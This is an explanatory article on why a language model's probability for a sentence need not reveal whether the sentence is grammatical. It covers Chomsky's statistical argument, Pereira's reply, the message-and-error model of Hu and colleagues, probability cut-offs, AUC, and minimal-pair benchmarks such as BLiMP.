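# Correctness and likelihood in language models: why the probability of a sentence may not show whether it is grammatical

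## What separates a correct sentence from a probable one?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, is a program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. By doing this for each word in turn, it also gives a probability to any whole sentence. A grammar sorts strings of words into those that belong to a language and those that do not. Probable sentences are often grammatical, because most of what people write is. But a sentence can obey every rule of English and still be one that hardly anyone would write, and some grammatical errors are common. Linguists have argued since the 1950s over whether statistics about how people use language could ever account for grammar. Large language models, which learn from those statistics and write fluent English, have reopened the argument. In this debate, "correct" means only "grammatical", so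 a correct sentence may be false, silly or rude.

### From the next word to the whole sentence

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, calculate the probability of a sentence with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. The model's probabilities come from counting pairs of words in 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The probability of "i want english food" is the product of five probabilities: that a sentence starts with "i" (0.25), that "want" follows "i" (0.33), that "english" follows "want" (0.0011), that "food" follows "english" (0.5) and that the sentence ends after "food" (0.68).

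0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 ≈ 0.000031

Large language models do the same multiplication, with two differences. They predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they predict each token from all the text before it. With the upright bar read as "given", the general rule is:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The probability of "i want english food", 0.000031, is small mostly because "english" rarely follows "want" in the Berkeley data. "Chinese" follows "want" about six times as often, and the same arithmetic gives "i want chinese food" a probability of roughly 0.00019. The two sentences have the same grammar, but people in Berkeley wanted Chinese food more often. Length also affects probability, because each extra word multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. Long sentences therefore tend to be less probable than short ones, however well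 formed they are.

Products like these soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The negative logarithm of a probability is its surprisal. A certain word has a surprisal of zero, and less probable words have higher surprisals. In natural logarithms, the five factors above have surprisals of 1.39, 1.11, 6.81, 0.69 and 0.39, which add up to 10.39. The word "english" accounts for about two thirds of the total.

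Even this toy model can rank an ungrammatical sentence above a grammatical one. In the restaurant data, the pair "to to" appears four times, probably because speakers stumbled, while "to want" never appears. A model that relies on raw counts therefore gives "to to" a small positive probability and "to want" a probability of zero, although "i used to want english food" is grammatical and "i want to to eat" is not. Modern models give every string some probability, but that alone does not ensure that they rank grammatical strings above ungrammatical ones.

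### Grammatical, acceptable, plausible

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of its language. Its acceptability is how good it sounds to a speaker. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, treat grammaticality as a property of the sentence itself and acceptability as a property of the sentence as someone perceives it. A sentence's plausibility is how well what it says fits what people know of the world.

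"Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" sounds dreadful but is grammatical. "Dog" can be a verb meaning to follow closely, and the sentence has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish", where the cats that dogs chase love fish. Speakers in experiments rate "More people have been to Russia than I have" highly, but it is ill-formed because "more people" needs a second group of people to compare with, and the sentence doesn't include one. Leivada and Westergaard's participants often explained it as meaning that people other than the speaker had been to Russia, which is not what the words mean.

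A sentence can be grammatical without being plausible, and plausible without being grammatical. Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), an early and influential statement of generative grammar, which describes a language by explicit rules for producing its sentences, has examples of both. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although nobody can picture what it describes, while "The child seems sleeping" is ungrammatical but describes an ordinary situation.

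Plausibility also affects probability, sometimes by enough to outweigh grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, combined "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges" into eight strings, three of which are grammatical. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gave those three a lower surprisal on average than the other five, so grammar does affect probability. But it gave the correct "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the incorrect "The moon emerge", probably because people mostly write about Earth's one moon.

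Linguists infer grammaticality from speakers' judgements of acceptability because no instrument measures it directly, and this makes the method somewhat circular. Chomsky's working answer was to start with sentences that are clearly grammatical or clearly ungrammatical, find the simplest grammar that classifies them correctly, and use that grammar to classify the doubtful ones. When a sentence in a language model test is labelled "ungrammatical", the label therefore reflects a linguist's analysis, and some labels are more reliable than others.

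Generative linguists explain the gap between rules and judgements by separating competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations, where memory is limited, attention wanders and speakers change plans halfway through. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get 4,817 × 936 wrong without paper, but the error doesn't show that they can't multiply. Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), placed grammaticality with competence and acceptability with performance. One of his examples is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". A speaker would normally move "up" next to "called", but no rule forbids leaving it at the end. Memory limits affect centre-embedding, the nesting of one clause in the middle of another, more severely. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, notes that usage-based construction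 grammar, a rival school, rejects the division between competence and performance, though Müller thinks the rejection is a mistake.

### Two properties, four kinds of sentence

Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, contrasted correctness with probability in a January 2026 lecture, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, giving one example for each combination of the two.

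| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Probable** | Kim danced | The key to the cabinets were missing |
| **Improbable** | The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | The a dog saw |

"Kim danced" is grammatical, and "The a dog saw" is not, because it has two articles in a row. "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" is harder to parse, but it is well formed because each verb has its subject. It means that the cabbage saw the lettuce and the lettuce absconded. The sentence is improbable partly because vegetables neither see nor abscond, and partly because English speakers seldom put a clause like that in the middle of a subject. "The key to the cabinets were missing" is ungrammatical because the subject is "key", so the verb should be "was". People write "were" because the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb, an error that linguists call agreement attraction.

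Katzir gives no probabilities for the four sentences, so "probable" here has to be a loose comparison. Reading it as raw string probability would be misleading, because length alone tends to make a seven-word sentence less probable than a four-word one. Whether a particular model assigns the cabinets sentence a relatively high probability has to be measured.

The grid shows which sentences can distinguish knowledge of grammar from knowledge of what people usually say. Suppose Rita and Frank mark sentences as correct or incorrect. Rita knows all the rules of English but has no idea what people usually say, while Frank knows no rules and relies on an excellent sense of how often people say things. Both pass "Kim danced" and fail "The a dog saw", so we can't tell them apart by their marks on those sentences. Rita passes the lettuce sentence and fails the cabinets sentence, and Frank does the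 opposite. If ninety sentences in a test of a hundred were like "Kim danced" or "The a dog saw", Frank would score at least 90% even though he knows no rules. He would score zero if every sentence were like the lettuce or cabinets ones.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property such as grammaticality from a model's internal activity. In every model in the study, the grammatical sentence in a matched pair was on average more probable, so a probe that appeared to detect grammaticality might have been detecting probability. To test this, the study trained the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. The probe's accuracy on new sentences should drop to chance if it detects probability, but hardly change if it detects grammaticality.

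A subtler Frank might keep track of patterns as well as words. He could notice that English sometimes allows the sequence article, noun, article, noun, verb, verb, and accept the lettuce sentence on that basis. If the patterns are abstract enough, his sense of frequency starts to look like a grammar, and it is not obvious how abstract they have to be. Chomsky considered a version of this idea in 1957.

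### Chomsky's argument against statistics

*Syntactic Structures* treats a grammar as a device that produces all the grammatical strings of a language and none of the ungrammatical ones. Chomsky considered three shortcuts for telling which strings those are, and rejected each. The grammatical strings cannot simply be the ones in some collection of recorded speech, since any collection is finite and partly accidental, while speakers produce and understand new sentences all the time. Nor can they be the meaningful ones. Here he set two strings side by side:

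- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, and any speaker of English recognises that only "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical.

Chomsky used the same pair of strings to argue against the third shortcut, which equates "grammatical" with "statistically close to English". He thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English conversation, so a statistical model would rule out both "on identical grounds". But speakers read "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the normal melody of a sentence and the reversed string with a falling tone on every word, like a list, and they find the grammatical string much easier to remember. He also pointed out that someone who has never encountered either "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile" still knows at once which word fits.

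Chomsky argued that it begs the question to distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from its reversal by saying that only the first could occur in some far-fetched context. We would still need to explain why people are so sure of that.

He then made a broader claim, which matters more for language models than the famous pair does. Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) defines an "order of approximation" to English as the output of a model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. The restaurant model, which uses one preceding word, gives a second-order approximation. As the number of preceding words increases, the output looks more like English, because longer stretches are likely to come straight from the sample. But the model also excludes more and more grammatical sentences as too improbable, and it still allows vast numbers of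 ungrammatical strings. Chomsky argued that if all strings of a given length were ranked by how closely they approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would both be "scattered throughout the list, from top to bottom", so no cut-off could separate them.

Chomsky's claim about the pair of strings is weaker than his claim about the ranking. The first assumes that a statistical model must treat all unseen combinations alike, and Fernando Pereira showed in 2000 that a simple model need not. His result does not refute the claim about the ranking, because telling one sentence from its own reversal is far easier than using probability to separate all the grammatical strings of a given length from the ungrammatical ones. Still, Chomsky argued from examples that the two kinds of string would be scattered throughout the ranking, and he did not rank an actual list.

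Chomsky replied that speakers accept sequences of word classes they have never met, such as a longer run of adjectives than anyone has yet put between "I saw a" and "house". He also pointed to strings of the form "the man who … are here", where the gap can hold a verb phrase of any length. The opening and the ending each occur in grammatical sentences, but the whole is wrong because "man" and "are" do not agree. A model with a short fixed window will miss the error once the gap is long enough. This objection is much weaker against today's models, whose windows cover thousands of words. Chomsky did not rule out a more elaborate link between statistics and syntax, writing that he would "certainly not care to argue that any such relation is unthinkable".

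### The charge against language models

*Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) applies the old distinction between correct and probable sentences to large language models. The paper answers Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that models such as GPT-3 are serious theories of human language and that they refute Chomsky's approach. Katzir replies that people can tell the unlikely but correct from the likely but incorrect, and that large language models cannot, because they judge sentences only by likelihood. Katzir calls the distinction "entirely foreign to ChatGPT and its fellow LLMs" and does not think better performance by later models on particular examples would change this. The 2026 lecture makes the same objection, that "LLMs only output probabilities", and adds that people also separate the correct from the probable in art, moral judgement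 and science.

Stated this way, the charge can be tested, unlike a general complaint about statistics. If it is right, a language model given a likely error and an unlikely but correct alternative should generally favour the error.

But the fact that a model outputs only probabilities does not establish that it has no grasp of correctness. Human speakers output only sounds, yet linguists infer a grammar from them. Hu and colleagues agree with Katzir that probability and grammaticality are different, but they hold that comparing two sentences' probabilities can reveal grammatical knowledge when the sentences convey nearly the same content. Evidence against Katzir would be some trace of correctness, in a model's probabilities or in the internal activity that produces them, that likelihood alone cannot explain.

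## Why does training on text mix correctness with likelihood?

The text that a language model learns from carries no labels for right and wrong. During training, the model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the surprisal of the token that actually comes next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average penalty over the whole collection of text, or corpus. For a corpus of N tokens, the quantity to minimise is:

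average surprisal = −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Grammar does not appear in this formula, but learning grammar helps a model minimise its value. A model that has learned that "The keys to the cabinet" is a plural subject can put most of its probability on verbs like "are" and little on verbs like "is", and it will usually be right. But training rewards a rule only to the extent that writers follow it.

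### Training copies the errors too

Suppose that "The key to the cabinets" occurs 100 times in a corpus, with "is" as the next word 90 times and "are" 10 times. A model gives "is" a probability of q and "are" the rest. Its average surprisal at that point, in natural logarithms, is:

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

This is 0.69 if q is 0.5, 0.33 if q is 0.9, and 0.47 if q is 0.99. It is lowest when q is 0.9, the share of writers who got the verb right. It is infinite if q is 1, so a model that always follows the agreement rule does worst, because it gives zero probability to each "are" in the corpus.

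A model's average surprisal is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the text, and it is zero only when the two match. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the corpus distribution, including mistakes as often as people make them.

No real model reaches that point. Most long stretches of text occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and the formula does not determine how. The model might smooth over an occasional mistake or extend a common one to new sentences. Rare constructions also have little effect on the average. If not knowing a rule adds 5 units of surprisal on one token in a million, a model's average rises by only 0.000005, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the rule. This applies to base models, which are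 trained only to predict text. Chatbots are trained further afterwards.

### Why every string gets some probability

A neural language model first gives each token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(token i) = e^(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(scoreⱼ)

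Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with scores of 5, 3 and −2. Raising e to each score gives 148.4, 20.1 and 0.14, and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0008. Since e raised to any score is above zero, every token has some probability in every context, apart from rounding in the computer. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero, even for an ungrammatical string like "The a dog saw".

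In some linguistic theories, an ideal grammar would give every ungrammatical string a probability of zero. Hu and colleagues accept that language models cannot do this, and they don't think it would be desirable, because people write ungrammatical sentences and a useful model has to handle them. (Other designs can give some strings zero probability, as a later section explains.) A model could still, in principle, rank every grammatical string above every ungrammatical string of the same length. Chomsky thought statistics could not even separate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse.

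### Pereira's reply to Chomsky

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that Chomsky's argument rests on an unstated assumption that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything absent from its data. This is true of a model that uses raw frequencies, like the restaurant model that ruled out "to want". But smoothing avoids the problem by taking a little probability from combinations that occur in the data and giving it to ones that don't. Pereira noted that one smoothing method, from Turing and Good, was published in 1953, four years before *Syntactic Structures*.

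Pereira tested Chomsky's two strings on an aggregate bigram model. This predicts each word from the one before it, as the restaurant model does, but it goes by way of word classes:

P(next word | word) = Σ P(class | word) × P(next word | class)

The sum runs over all the classes. A word can belong to several classes to different degrees, and nobody defines the classes in advance. The training algorithm estimates how likely each class is to have linked each pair of neighbouring words in the corpus. It then uses those estimates to revise the probabilities in the formula, and repeats both steps.

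Saul and Pereira described this kind of model in *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing* in 1997. They trained several versions on 78 million words of business news with a vocabulary of 60,000 words. A table of every possible word pair would need 3.6 billion probabilities, while a model with 16 classes needs about 1.9 million. Some of the classes resembled familiar groups of words, such as one in a 32-class version that attracted "can", "could", "may", "should", "will" and "would". On new text, a model based on raw counts of word pairs gave 4.5% of the words a probability of zero, but the class models gave every pair some probability. Even if "green ideas" never appeared in the training text, a class model can estimate its probability from words that behave like "green" and appeared before "ideas" or words like it.

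Pereira trained a very simple statistical model, with only 16 classes, on newspaper text. It gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse order. So Chomsky was wrong that any statistical model would have to reject both strings "on identical grounds". Pereira rightly concluded only that such a model can meet "Chomsky's particular challenge".

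Other models give much smaller ratios. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) reports a ratio of about 38 for a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. *What can language models tell us about language?* (Futrell, 2026) tests GPT-2 on a new nonsense sentence, "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", which is unlikely to be in its training data. GPT-2 gave the sentence a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and its reversal about 2⁻⁹³, a ratio of only about 8.

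A complete reversal is also an easy test. Chomsky's five words have 120 possible orders, and Sprouse and colleagues tested all of them. They collected 28,560 judgements of which of two orders sounded better and used the chess ranking system to turn these into a rating for each order. Every order contains the same words, so only their arrangement can affect its probability. The correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings was 0.32 for trigram models and 0.44 for a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, so the models accounted for 10% to 20% of the variation in the ratings. Both learned from 100 million words, very little by current standards, and a modern model may well do better. But the result shows that getting one pair right is little evidence that a model will rank the other orders as people do.

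Pereira's model also can't track agreement between a verb and a subject that is several words back. It predicts a verb only from the word before it, so it gives "are" the same probability after "The key to the cabinets" as after "The keys to the cabinets". The model can pass Chomsky's test without any rule linking a verb to its subject.

Pereira's result also does not refute Chomsky's broader claim that ranking word sequences of the same length by probability fails to separate the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. GPT-2 behaves much as Chomsky predicted. Futrell found that it gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. Both have four words, but the ungrammatical one is about 64 times as probable.

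### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues explain such cases with a simple model of how text comes about. A writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. A message here includes the choice of phrasing as well as the meaning, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages. The probability of a string s is then:

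P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the writer expresses the message grammatically and 0 if not. P(m) is how often people want to convey the message, P(g | m) is how often they express it grammatically or ungrammatically, and P(s | m, g) is how often the result is this particular string. The formula adds up all the ways of producing a string because the same words can be one writer's correct sentence and another writer's mistake. A string is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message, and ungrammatical if it can only be produced by mistake.

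Let ε be the chance that a writer makes an error, and K the number of different errors they could make at any point. The chance of one particular error is then about ε/K, and the chance of two particular errors is about (ε/K)². Hu and colleagues use these approximations to simplify the sum.

A grammatical string gets a share of probability from its own message, which is (1 − ε) × P(m). It also gets a little from writers who meant something else and slipped, but those routes all include a factor of ε/K or smaller. If we ignore them, and treat 1 − ε as 1, what remains is:

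P(grammatical string) ≈ P(its message)

An ungrammatical string has no message of its own, so all its probability comes from slips. Routes with two or more errors are so much less likely than routes with one that we can ignore them too:

P(ungrammatical string) ≈ (ε/K) × P(messages one error away)

Suppose that writers make an error 1% of the time and that there are ten possible errors. Then ε/K is 0.01/10, or 0.001, and each error makes a string a thousand times less probable. Take a common message with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and a rare one with a probability of 10⁻¹²:

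| | Correct | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common message** | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| **Rare message** | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

The common message with one error is a thousand times as probable as the rare message in perfect English, and with two errors it is still as probable. Within each row, though, the correct version is more probable than the faulty one, and by the same factor in every row. Comparing two versions of one message therefore reveals the error, but if the messages differ, the comparison may show only which message is more common.

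An error in this example adds 6.9 units of surprisal to the sentence's total. The word "english" added 6.81 in the restaurant sentence "i want english food". Breaking a rule of grammar and asking for an unpopular cuisine raise the total by nearly the same amount, so the total doesn't show which one happened.

The example also shows how a model can write almost perfect English and still give many errors a higher probability than many correct sentences, a combination Hu and colleagues call counterintuitive. Grammatical strings together hold 99% of the probability in the example, so a string sampled at random from this distribution would be ungrammatical only 1% of the time. But that 99% is spread over an enormous number of sentences, most of them individually very improbable.

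### The moon example

The eight strings about emerging moons illustrate the account on a real model. Three are grammatical, and each has a different message. "The moon emerges" is about a unique moon, "A moon emerges" is about an unspecified moon, and "The moons emerge" is about more than one. Hu and colleagues expect the message about a unique moon to be the most common and the one about several moons the least, at least on Earth.

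Changing one word counts as one error. "A moon emerge" is one error away from "A moon emerges" and two away from each of the other grammatical strings, so a reader can be fairly sure what the writer meant. "The moon emerge" is less clear. It is one error away from "The moon emerges" and also one away from "The moons emerge", so its probability is:

P("The moon emerge") ≈ (ε/K) × [P(unique moon) + P(several moons)]

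The probability of "The moons emerge" is roughly P(several moons). If ε/K is 0.001, the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" becomes more probable once people write about the unique moon around a thousand times as often as they write about several moons. On this account, GPT-2 may have learned agreement even though it assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge".

Names can have the same effect. "He went to the store herself" is ungrammatical and "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical, but people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". A model might assign the first sentence a higher probability just because the name is rare. A fair test would use the same subject in both sentences, for example by comparing "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "Cordelia went to the store themselves".

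The account helps both sides of the argument with Katzir. It explains why a model that has learned the rules could still give an error a higher probability than a correct sentence, so such rankings are poor evidence that a model has not learned them. But the account describes how people produce text, and it does not show that a model represents messages and errors separately. Frank, the marker who judges only by how often people say things, would arrive at exactly the same probabilities if his sense of frequency were good enough.

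### Where the assumptions could fail

The derivation needs several assumptions. Hu and colleagues consider them generally plausible, and add that cases where the assumptions fail might be informative about how models behave.

- Each message has one correct wording, and each correct wording has one message. Ambiguous sentences seem to violate this, but the account gets round the problem by bundling all the meanings of a string into a single message. One effect is that any reason for avoiding a correct phrasing, such as awkward nesting, counts as a fact about the message. "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" is improbable because its message is rare, and part of what makes it rare is the choice to nest the clause.
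- Errors are rare. This is reasonable for edited prose, and less so for hurried messages or the writing of people still learning the language.
- The error rate is much the same for every message. Hu and colleagues mention an exception themselves: people may be more likely to go wrong when the correct wording has three levels of centre-embedding. "The key to the cabinets" is probably another, since the plural "cabinets" invites a plural verb. If writers made one particular error more often than they got a sentence right, a model that copied the corpus perfectly would prefer the error, even in a comparison between two versions of the same message.
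- All errors are equally likely. In reality, people write "are" for "is" much more often than they put two articles in a row. If one popular error accounted for nine tenths of all the slips in the numerical example, its version of the common message would have a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁹.
- A grammatical string is not one slip away from a far more common one. "She moved to the untied states" is grammatical, but nearly everyone who types it means "United". If a message with a probability of 10⁻¹² is one error away from a message with a probability of 10⁻⁶, slips give its string a probability of about 10⁻⁹. That is a thousand times what its own message contributes, so the string's probability is almost entirely the probability of a typing error.
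- Distant messages do not matter. This fails when an ungrammatical string is one error away from an obscure sentence but two errors away from a very common one. In the numerical example, the route from the common message would contribute 10⁻¹² and the route from the rare message only 10⁻¹⁵.
- In a minimal pair, the faulty string's neighbours are about as common, relative to the intended message, as they are in other pairs. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one word, but the faulty string is also next to the much more common "The moon emerges", which inflates its probability.

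For the account to predict a model's probabilities, the model must also have learned the distribution of its corpus reasonably well. Hu and colleagues think this is a fair assumption for moderately large models trained on text from the internet. It is weakest for rare constructions, which training puts the least pressure on the model to learn. When a model gives a low probability to a deeply nested sentence, we cannot tell from the probability alone whether the message is rare or the model has not learned the construction.

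### Why long sentences defeat any cut-off

No fixed probability cut-off above zero can accept every grammatical English sentence, even if nobody ever makes an error, because sentences can be any length. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, point out that the probabilities of all strings add up to one. At most 100 strings can therefore have a probability of 0.01 or more, and in general at most 1/c strings can reach a cut-off of c. But English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, since we can always add "and Kim danced" to the end of one. Any cut-off above zero will therefore reject all but a finite number of them.

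A cut-off of zero does not separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, because a softmax model assigns every string a probability above zero. For any ungrammatical string, only finitely many strings can be at least as probable. As Hu and colleagues observe, infinitely many grammatical sentences must therefore be less probable than that string.

An ungrammatical string can be more probable than many grammatical sentences, even if we count only sentences of fifteen words. Suppose the two adjectives, two nouns and one verb in "The ancient crustacean ate the tired snail" could each be any of 1,000 words. That makes 10¹⁵ sentences, most of them silly but all grammatical. Joining two of them with "and" gives 10³⁰ sentences of fifteen words each. If the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁹, at most 2⁴⁹ strings, or about 560 trillion, can be as probable. So nearly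 all of those 10³⁰ grammatical sentences must be less probable.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that a sentence picked at random will be exactly that one, and for most good sentences the chance is tiny. Lau and colleagues give the example of a sentence about hunting that occurs once in the British National Corpus, which has almost five million sentences. Finding it again in another collection of the same size would be very surprising. Yet speakers gave it an average rating of 3.69 out of 4.

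A probability cut-off also fails to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the two groups match in length and vocabulary. Clark, Giorgolo and Lappin (2013), in *Towards a Statistical Model of Grammaticality*, took sentences from the British National Corpus and made two damaged copies of each, one with two words swapped and one with all the words in reverse order. The three groups therefore matched exactly in length and vocabulary, yet the log probabilities of the damaged sentences overlapped completely with those of the originals. The sentences within each group still varied widely in length and in how common their words were, and a short everyday sentence can be more probable backwards than a long, unusual one in the right order.

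## Can a score computed from probabilities sort correct sentences from incorrect ones?

Researchers can use a model's probabilities to test its grammar in two ways. They can take a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and check whether the model gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Or they can score many unrelated sentences and look for a cut-off that separates the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. A model can get every pair right even if no cut-off separates the unrelated sentences well.

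Take the common and the rare message from the earlier numerical example. The correct version of each message and the version with one error make a minimal pair, with these log probabilities to base 10:

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| **Common message** | −6 | −9 |
| **Rare message** | −12 | −15 |

The grammatical sentence scores higher in both pairs, so the model's accuracy on pairs is 100%. But no single cut-off sorts all four sentences correctly. A cut-off of −8 rejects both ungrammatical sentences, but it also rejects the grammatical one at −12. Lowering it to −13 accepts both grammatical sentences, along with the ungrammatical one at −9.

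A measure called AUC shows how well a score sorts sentences without anyone having to pick a cut-off. It compares every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, whether or not they come from the same pair, and counts how often the grammatical sentence scores higher. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to this:

AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of grammatical sentences × number of ungrammatical sentences)

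In the example, the grammatical sentence at −6 scores higher than both ungrammatical sentences, and the one at −12 scores higher than only the one at −15. The grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A score unrelated to grammaticality would have an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect score would have an AUC of 1.

Adding rarer messages makes the sorting worse. With a third pair at −18 and −21, the AUC falls to 0.67, and with ten pairs spaced the same way it falls to 0.55. Accuracy on pairs stays at 100%.

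### How minimal-pair benchmarks work

BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020, is the standard collection of minimal pairs in English. It has 67 sets of about 1,000 pairs, and each set covers one grammatical contrast. A program built the sentences by filling templates with words from a list that records each word's grammatical features. A typical pair is "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%.

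Researchers have since built similar benchmarks for many other languages, though some cover very little grammar. MultiBLiMP spans 101 languages but tests only subject-verb agreement, which current models already handle well, according to *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). *BLiMP-RO* (2026) reports that a Romanian version of GPT-2 chose the right sentence in 95.5% of agreement pairs, while people scored 95.4% on a smaller sample. Models trained from scratch for the study scored between 54.7% and 67.5%, so not every model does well in this format.

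Still, a model can score above 50% without having learned much grammar. The pairs in *BLiMPPI* (2026) test polarity items, words like "ever" that usually need a negative or a question nearby. For example, "Nobody has ever called" is fine, but "Somebody has ever called" is not. Simple models that predict each word from the previous four got an average of 63.2% of pairs right across the benchmark's languages. These models don't represent sentence structure, so the 13 points above chance came from local word statistics.

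Models might also pass because the grammatical sentences contain many familiar word combinations. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests this by rebuilding all 67 sets with nouns, verbs and adjectives of controlled frequency. The typical content word in the rarest version is about 160 times rarer than in the most common one. One pair with rarer words is "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist".

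The rare words made the grammatical sentences much less probable but hardly affected the comparisons. Seven base models got 76% to 79% of the pairs right with common words, and lost only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points with the rarest ones. In the rarest version, 86% of the word combinations that White and Arase checked, such as a verb and its object, never occur in a large corpus of American English, compared with 9% in the original BLiMP. Frank, the marker who judges only by how often people say things, could not have done this well by remembering which words go together, and would need to have noticed more general patterns.

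Accuracy fell most where the contrast depended on a fact about a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because you can readjust something but you can't flounce it. On one set of passive sentences like these, average accuracy dropped from about 80% to 66%. Three English speakers also judged a sample of the pairs. In the sets where the models had got worse, the speakers answered "cannot decide" for 32.5% of the rarest pairs, compared with 15.6% of the common ones. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from unclear test sentences, although a smaller drop remained when White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended.

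Sentence probabilities can be a less reliable guide to grammar in chatbots than in base models. The base version of Gemma 4 31B got 77.4% of pairs right, but its instruction-trained version got only 58.9%. The effect varies a lot between models. A Qwen model lost about one point, and a Llama model gained one. White and Arase suggest that chatbots' probabilities partly reflect what the models have learned about the format of a dialogue.

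### Testing the account of messages and errors

Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from their account of how messages and errors determine a sentence's probability, and tested them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Meta's much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and two smaller models for Chinese.

Hu and colleagues predicted that the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair would be correlated. If probability depended only on grammar, every ungrammatical sentence would have a probability close to zero. If it depends mostly on the message, the ungrammatical sentence should be more probable when its grammatical partner is, as in the example above, where −9 is paired with −6 and −15 with −12. The probabilities were strongly correlated in both languages. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning.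 They estimated this difference with a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

This correlation supports the idea that content affects probability, but it is poor evidence that grammar does. Paired sentences share most of their words, so a model based only on word frequency would produce a similar correlation.

Hu and colleagues next predicted that a more serious error would widen the gap between the two sentences in a pair, both in probability and in people's ratings. They used existing ratings, which people had given to one sentence at a time on a seven-point scale. The English sentences came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. Some of the published pairs had little wording in common. One matched a sentence about apples falling onto a deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore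 dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most.

In both languages, pairs with a larger gap in ratings tended to have a larger gap in log probability. This is better evidence about grammar, because subtracting one sentence's score from the other's cancels out much of what the two sentences have in common. In English, the match between models and people was weaker for pairs whose meanings were further apart, which the account also predicts. The Chinese data showed no clear sign of this, but the set was small, with 213 items, and its pairs varied less in how far apart their meanings were. Hu and colleagues also suggest that the model they used to compare meanings may work less well in Chinese, or that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect slightly different things.

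Finally, they predicted that probability would sort unpaired sentences poorly. They pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each of five English datasets and tried five scoring formulas, including raw probability. The AUC never exceeded 0.75 for either model, though both got about 80% of minimal pairs right.

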